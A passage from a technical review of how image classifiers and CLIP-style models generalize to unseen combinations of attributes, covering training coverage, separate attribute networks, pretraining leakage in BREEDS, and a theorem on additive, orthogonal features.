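The study trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets, varying $c$ while keeping the size and variety of the training data fixed. Accuracy mostly rose with $c$. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were nearly 100% accurate when test images shared two or more values with a training image, but they struggled at $c = 1$. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not help. The researchers chose checkpoints using only images of seen combinations, so these scores lack the optimistic bias of those from Uselis and colleagues.

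They are also stricter because an answer counts only if every attribute is right. A model that gets each of six attributes right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 74%.

At $c = 0$, where test images have attribute values that never occur in training, no model generalized properly on any dataset. Sethi and colleagues found a similar divide between new combinations and new values. They trained models at 75% coverage to draw circles of a requested size and position. These models got both attributes right at least 99.7% of the time for new combinations, but size accuracy was 21.8% for sizes outside the training range, and position accuracy was 3.7% for new positions. In separate tests on single attributes, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not clearly improve results on values absent from training.

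Coverage did not help with every pair of attributes, even for new combinations. When the diffusion models had to draw a given number of objects of a given shape, they got the shape right only 10.0% of the time at 75% coverage, mostly because neighbouring objects merged.

Size and shape were also hard to combine. Size accuracy was 72.3% at the same coverage. Two thirds of the size errors were triangles of one size, drawn about 8% too large. The same size setting produces a different area for each shape, so the two attributes interact.

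### Separate parts for separate attributes

Even with the same training coverage, some networks also generalize better to held-out combinations than others. Madan and colleagues compared a shared network, which predicts category and viewpoint from the same features, with a separate network for each attribute. The shared network did as well or slightly better on seen combinations, but the separate networks did far better on held-out ones. Doubling the width of the shared network hardly changed its results, so size does not explain the difference.

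Madan and colleagues explain the difference by *specialization*. A neuron in the network is useful for recognizing a car model from a new angle if it responds to that model much more than to others, and equally from every angle. They scaled each neuron's activity to lie between 0 and 1 and scored these two properties as

$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

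Here $\hat{a}$ is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category and $\bar{a}$ is its average for the others, while $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints. The specialization score is $\sqrt{S \cdot I}$. A neuron with an activity of 0.9 for one car model from every viewpoint and 0.1 for all other models scores 0.89. If its activity for that model ranged from 0.5 to 1 across viewpoints but still averaged 0.9, the score would fall to 0.63.

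Neurons specialized more as training coverage increased, and more in separate networks than in a shared one. A shared network must encode both attributes in the same features, which may make it harder for neurons to respond to only one.

A separate network for every attribute takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* proposes *Attribute Invariant Networks* (AINs) as a compromise. Each attribute has its own first layer and its own last layer, and all attributes use the same layers in between. The image passes through the shared layers once per attribute, so a mistake about colour changes the first layer for colour but not the one for shape. Accuracy on held-out combinations, in %, was:

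| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| *Extra parameters* | *none* | *6–16%* | *300–600%* |

AINs gained an average of 23.4 points across all six datasets. Much of that comes from I-RAVEN, a dataset of simple geometric figures, and the average without it is about 17 points. AINs save less computation than memory because the shared layers have to run again for each attribute.

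Keeping the first layers separate does not guarantee that they ignore the other attributes. In the grid of three digits, an AIN or a separate network could also use the clue from colour.

Kapl and colleagues tested a different separation, by object instead of by attribute. An *object-centric* model summarizes a scene in a few vectors, ideally one for each object, whereas an ordinary "dense" encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image. They compared the dense features of DINOv2, a pretrained image network, with an object-centric version built on top of it, which reduced 256 vectors to seven. A small or a larger transformer then answered the questions. On CLEVRTex, accuracy for scenes made of held-out objects was, in %:

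| Objects seen in training | Dense, small transformer | Object-centric, small transformer | Dense, larger transformer | Object-centric, larger transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

The object-centric version was clearly better with the small transformer. With the larger one, the dense features did better at high coverage and about equally well at low coverage. The differences were smaller in the other two visual worlds. Object-centric features therefore help most when computing power is limited. They do not make up for low coverage, since every model in the table scored at least 19 points lower with 20% of the objects than with 80%.

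Better image features could not have removed this loss entirely, because even a model given perfect information about each object needed to see enough combinations of attributes in training. Kapl and colleagues also trained a transformer that received the true shape, size and material of every object instead of an image. On CLEVRTex, it answered almost all questions about held-out objects correctly after training on 80% of the objects, but it struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%.

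## What pretraining changes, and whether the group is still absent

When a network starts from random weights, researchers know every combination it has trained on. But most people who build an image classifier start with a *backbone*, a network already trained on a large collection of images, and *fine-tune* it, which means they continue training it on their own data. A group can then be missing from the fine-tuning data even though the backbone has trained on many examples of it.

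### Clean and leaking results on BREEDS

BREEDS is especially exposed to this problem because its images come from ImageNet, a very common pretraining set. A standard ImageNet backbone has trained on about 1,300 photographs labelled "papillon". If someone fine-tunes it on the source half of Living-17, the only dogs in the fine-tuning data are bloodhounds and Pekinese, but the network could already distinguish a papillon from ImageNet's 999 other classes. The papillon is therefore no longer an absent group. The test still measures something reasonable, which is whether the label "dog" carries over from two familiar breeds to two other familiar breeds.

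Published results differ in how they handle this:

| Work | Tasks | Starting point | Target subclasses absent from all training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | all four | random weights | yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Living-17 | random weights | yes |
| Su and colleagues | Living-17, Non-living-26 | random weights | yes |
| Garg and colleagues | all four | random weights | no, present without labels |
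| Zeng and colleagues | all four | random weights | no, source and target share subclasses |
| Li and colleagues | Living-17, Entity-30 | random weights, but with a pretrained image encoder | uncertain |
| To and colleagues | Living-17 | pretrained ResNet-50 | probably not |
| *PRIME* (2023) | Living-17 | pretrained ResNet-50 | probably not |

Starting from random weights does not guarantee that the test subclasses were absent from training. Zeng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the original BREEDS schedule, but they state in their appendix that source and target have the same subclass labels. This probably explains why their baseline averaged 82.4% on the target, while the 2020 ResNet-18 averaged 53%. Their gains from the class hierarchy are therefore not evidence about withheld subclasses.

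*PRIME*, a method for describing in words the images that a model gets wrong, started from a backbone pretrained with DINO, which uses images without labels. The DINO ResNet-50 that Yang and colleagues tested was pretrained on ImageNet. If *PRIME* used the same weights, its backbone had been trained on images of the target animals, but without their labels. The fine-tuning took five passes through the training images, while Santurkar and colleagues trained networks from random weights for 450 passes on the same task. Much of a fine-tuned model's ability therefore probably comes from its pretrained backbone.

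A leak through pretraining can matter more than the choice of training method. ERM scores on Living-17 differ by 20 points between SubpopBench and To and colleagues' work, and pretraining probably accounts for most of that gap. No method in SubpopBench's main comparison gained more than 5.4 points over ERM. A new method that started from a pretrained backbone would therefore appear to be a large improvement over SubpopBench's scores, even if the method itself added nothing. To and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing their prototypes with ERM on the same backbone, but their gain still does not show how well features learned from the source animals would work on new ones.

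A backbone's pretraining data may also include the test photographs themselves. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) searched for ImageNet validation images that also occur in ImageNet's training set and classed 789 of the 50,000 as "hard" leaks. A ResNet-50 got only 30.2% of these right, compared with 80.4% of the whole validation set. The likely reason is that 778 of them have a different label in the training set, so the network had learned labels that are scored as wrong, while it got the other 11 right.

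In BREEDS, such duplicates could help even a network that starts from random weights. If the same photograph were labeled "laptop" in the training set and "notebook" in the validation set, the network would have trained on a supposedly withheld image with the correct superclass label, because both subclasses belong to "digital computer". But only 1.6% of validation images are hard leaks, so duplicates matter much less than a backbone pretrained on the whole subclass.

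### Larger pretraining sets

In 2023, Yang and colleagues also tested whether more pretraining data raises worst-group accuracy. They used three image datasets: CheXpert, NICO++ and Waterbirds. The table shows their results, in %, for ERM with a vision transformer and no attribute labels:

| Pretraining data | Images | CheXpert | NICO++ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 40.4 | 33.3 | 49.4 |
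| ImageNet with 21,841 classes | 14 million | 47.5 | 50.0 | 69.9 |
| Instagram photos with hashtags | 3.6 billion | 52.5 | 50.0 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, with captions | 400 million | 42.2 | 33.3 | 26.5 |
| LAION-2B, with captions | 2.3 billion | 49.2 | 30.0 | 45.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining sets seem to increase worst-group accuracy. The first three rows support this, but the two CLIP rows do not. Both CLIP models were pretrained on far more images than either ImageNet model, yet they did worse on Waterbirds than the model pretrained on the smallest set. The kind of label, or the way the model learns from it, must matter too.

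Only NICO++ has groups that are absent from the training set, and its evidence is weak. The rise from 33.3% to 50.0% may come from a single test image, and a ResNet-50 scored 40.0% with either version of ImageNet. The missing pairs in NICO++ are ordinary scenes, such as a common object on grass or in water. A collection of 3.6 billion Instagram photos very likely contains them, so a gain could come from better general features or from examples of the group in the pretraining data.

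CheXpert offers a rough check on these two explanations, because Instagram images include few chest X-rays. The vision transformer's accuracy rose by 12 points from the smallest to the largest pretraining set, which suggests that general features help. However, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.3% with the larger version of ImageNet, so the benefit is not reliable.

### Combinations that web data leaves out

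Even billions of web images do not cover every combination. In a 2025 study of data scaling, Uselis and colleagues tabulated which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images. Most cells of the table are empty. The missing or very rare pairs include plausible ones, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

The table probably exaggerates the gaps in the images, because captions do not mention everything in a picture. Someone who posts a photograph of a doll's house may write "living room" and not mention a tiny seat. Other cells, such as "electric cheese", are empty because there is hardly anything of that kind to photograph.

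A sparse table can still be enough to predict the missing cells if the noun and adjective contribute additively. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives, the table has ten million cells, but 10,999 well-placed ones, about 0.1% of the table, would connect every noun to every adjective, directly or through other cells. The additive assumption is a bigger problem than sparsity, since melting does not change an apple the way it changes cheese.

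### CLIP trained on four mixtures

Testing whether pretraining itself produces compositional generalization requires controlling what the pretraining data contains. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did this by training CLIP models on data mixtures they assembled themselves. They ask whether a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, can recognize a sketch of a dog.

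Their base data is almost entirely captioned photographs. They added images from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in several styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles (Quickdraw). They split the classes into two sets. Training could include sketches of classes in the first set, and the test images were always sketches of classes in the second. The test images therefore stayed the same when the training mixture changed, and the training sets were similar in size.

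CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a caption for each possible class, such as "a sketch of a dog", and choosing the closest. The models had to choose among all DomainNet classes. Accuracy on the test sketches, in %, was:

| Training images | Sketches in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | none | 19.5 |
| Photographs | first set of classes | 19.2 |
| Photographs and four other styles | none | 30.1 |
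| Photographs and four other styles | first set of classes | 28.1 |
| Photographs and four other styles | all classes, including the tested ones | 44.3 |

The first four rows are the main mixtures, and the last shows how the model performs when no group is absent. Adding other styles raises accuracy by about ten points, even though none of the added images is a sketch. A model trained on photographs, paintings and clip art of dogs is more likely to learn what stays the same across styles. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one by one, some helped much more than others and a few slightly lowered accuracy.

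Adding sketches of some classes to the training data lowers accuracy on sketches of the others, by 0.3 points when they are added to photographs only and by 2.0 points when they are added to the other styles. Adding clip art of some classes makes little difference on clip art of the others, where accuracy goes from 27.4% to 27.6%.

The additive theory would suggest the opposite. If the parts contribute additively, sketches of some classes are enough to predict sketches of the others, whereas "sketch" is a new value if training includes no sketches. The second mixture therefore contained the necessary information, but the network did not use it.

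### Why partial exposure can hurt

Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut. Every sketch in training shows a class from the first set, so the style becomes evidence for those classes. At test time, this evidence is wrong for every image. The shape-and-water rule in Waterbirds fails in the same way.

To test this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches of classes that are not in DomainNet at all and so are never among the possible answers. Accuracy on the same test images, in %, changed as follows:

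| Other styles in training | Sketches of possible answers | Sketches of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19.2 | 27.1 |
| four | 28.1 | 36.9 |

The gains of 7.9 and 8.8 points support the explanation. With four other styles, the replacement sketches beat the mixture without sketches by 6.8 points, so training on a style helps when the style is not associated with a wrong answer. The best score, 36.9%, closes about 70% of the gap between training on photographs only and training with the tested groups included.

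The experiment does not show that the model has stopped linking style and class. It may still associate sketches with the classes it saw as sketches, but those classes are no longer among the available answers. Some of the errors might return if a user added those classes. The replacement sketches also came from a different collection, ImageNet-Sketch, so they may have been more varied or more useful in other ways.

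The result means that collecting examples of a few classes in a new style can be worse than collecting none in that style if the model must later choose between those classes and others.

The overall pattern was the same with two other base datasets, two other image network types and a different training loss. An ordinary classifier also improved with more styles, but CLIP still did better. All of these models are small by web-scale standards, with base sets of about 0.5 to 10 million images.

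Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran two earlier experiments on larger data. In one, they removed everything except natural photographs from CLIP's training data, and its advantage over ImageNet models on unusual images largely disappeared. In the other, they removed near-duplicates of test images, such as sketches, from a set of 200 million images, and accuracy fell only slightly. Kempf and colleagues think compositional generalization could explain the small drop. Another possibility is that many less similar sketches of the same classes remained, in which case the groups were never absent.

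### Shared features and the Quickdraw failure

If a model recognizes sketched dogs because it has learned about dogs in other styles, it should use some of the same features for dogs in every style. Kempf and colleagues checked this with *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a network's output as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. For each class, they compared the most important features between pairs of styles. Training on more styles raised the proportion of shared features by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 3 to 4 for sketches.

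Generalization failed on Quickdraw. When training included all the other styles and doodles of some classes, the model recognized 50.7% of new doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from classes it had not seen as doodles. The shortcut from style to class may contribute to this failure but cannot fully explain it, because generalization also failed when training contained no doodles.

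Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of the captions named the style, which could have led the model to keep doodles apart from all other images. When the researchers used only captions that did not name the style, the final features of doodles moved closer to those of the other styles. Accuracy did not improve. It was 46.2% on seen classes and 0.7% on unseen ones.

They then looked at the steps before the final features. For each class and style, they identified a *circuit*, the neurons that contribute most to the model's answer and the strongest connections between them. Quickdraw scored 0.218 on a measure of circuit similarity, compared with 0.268 for the other styles. Quickdraw's middle-layer features were also less similar to those of the other styles. The model seems to process doodles through partly separate circuits, which work for the classes whose doodles it trained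 on but can't use what the model learned about the other classes from photographs.

This evidence is correlational. Doodles look very different from other images, and that alone could cause both the separate route and the errors. A stronger test would force the network to share more of its circuits and check whether accuracy on unseen classes rises.

### Frozen features on held-out cells

Most users of CLIP or DINO keep the network *frozen*, meaning its weights no longer change, and train only a small classifier, called a *probe* or *readout*, on its features. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues tested such probes on the same grids they had used for networks trained from random weights. Here, a held-out cell is absent only from the probe's training data. CLIP's own training data, which came from the web, probably includes many red hearts and blue digits.

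Their first test assumes that features are exact sums of one vector per attribute value. They estimated these vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify images of unseen combinations. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset, and all the models did so on the backgrounds of rendered animal scenes. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. No model was near perfect on everything, so the features are only partly additive.

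The second test drops the assumption and trains a probe with up to two hidden layers on the seen cells. All the pretrained models did better on unseen cells than a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. They also kept improving as the probe trained on more combinations, so pretraining reduced but did not remove the need to cover more combinations in training.

### When additive features are necessary

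Additive features make it possible to predict unseen combinations, but perhaps other kinds of features would do as well. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that under certain conditions they would not. The theorem concerns a frozen network and a readout that someone trains on some of the combinations. It has three conditions:

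- *Divisibility*: for every combination of attribute values, some region of the feature space exists where the readout gives exactly that combination as its answer.
- *Transferability*: a readout trained on any of the allowed training sets classifies all combinations correctly, including the unseen ones.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different allowed training sets give the same probabilities for every image.

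The proof covers attributes with two values each and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. With $k$ attributes, the allowed training sets can be either all sets of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, which is one more than half of the total, or all sets made up of one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single attribute. For two attributes, both rules allow any three of the four combinations, as in Waterbirds with one group removed.

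If the conditions hold, the features $z_c$ of each combination $c$ must satisfy

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i} \quad \text{and} \quad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) \ \text{ for } i \neq j.$$

The first part is linear factorization. The second is that changing different attributes moves the features in perpendicular directions.

A small example shows why the right angle matters. Here are two ways to place four groups in a plane:

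| Group | Right-angled | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Both arrangements are additive. Going from circle to square adds (1, 0) in each, and going from red to blue adds (0, 1) in the first and (1, 1) in the second. If a linear readout is trained to recognize shape without the blue circles, gradient descent tends towards the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. In both arrangements, this is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 0.5. Blue circles lie on the correct side of this line in the right-angled arrangement, but on the squares' side in the slanted one.

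If blue squares are missing instead, the readout classifies them correctly in both arrangements. The slanted features therefore work for some training sets and fail for others, which violates transferability. A method that adds and subtracts groups, like CRM, could still locate the blue circles in the slanted arrangement, because red circle plus blue square minus red square gives (1, 1). Ordinary training does not do this calculation, so it also needs the right angle.

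The theorem must be restricted to linear readouts, because a sufficiently flexible readout could memorize the right answer for each combination however the features were arranged. Stability is a strong requirement, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization. A model that is right 95% of the time on unseen combinations does not exactly satisfy either stability or transferability, so the theorem does not imply that its features are additive. The theorem also does not cover networks whose features for an image depend on a prompt, as they may in a multimodal chatbot.

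Current models are unlikely to be limited by the number of dimensions in their features. Uselis and colleagues also proved that linear readouts for $k$ attributes need at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each attribute has. Their version of dSprites has six attributes, so its readouts need at least six dimensions, and networks like CLIP have hundreds.

### How close current image models come

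In the same 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues measured the structure in a wide range of pretrained models, including CLIP, the related SigLIP and three generations of DINO. To stop unrelated information in the features from lowering the $R^2$ score for additivity, they kept only the part that the readouts use and rescaled it so that a few strong directions could not dominate.

With this correction, $R^2$ was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and datasets, while the random baselines scored between 0.12 and 0.42. A perfectly additive model would score 1, so current models are only partly additive. Their directions for different attributes were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

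To compare this with accuracy, they trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets (dSprites, MPI3D and rendered animals), models with a higher $R^2$ were more accurate on the unseen combinations. The correlation held when they varied the share of combinations in training from 0.1% to 99.9%, and when they used captions as the classifier instead of a trained readout.

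The correlation makes $R^2$ useful for comparing backbones, but it does not show that additive features cause the higher accuracy. The models differ in size, training data and training method, and a generally better model could score higher on both $R^2$ and accuracy. Measuring $R^2$ also requires labelled images of the combinations, so it cannot replace a test when no images of a group exist.
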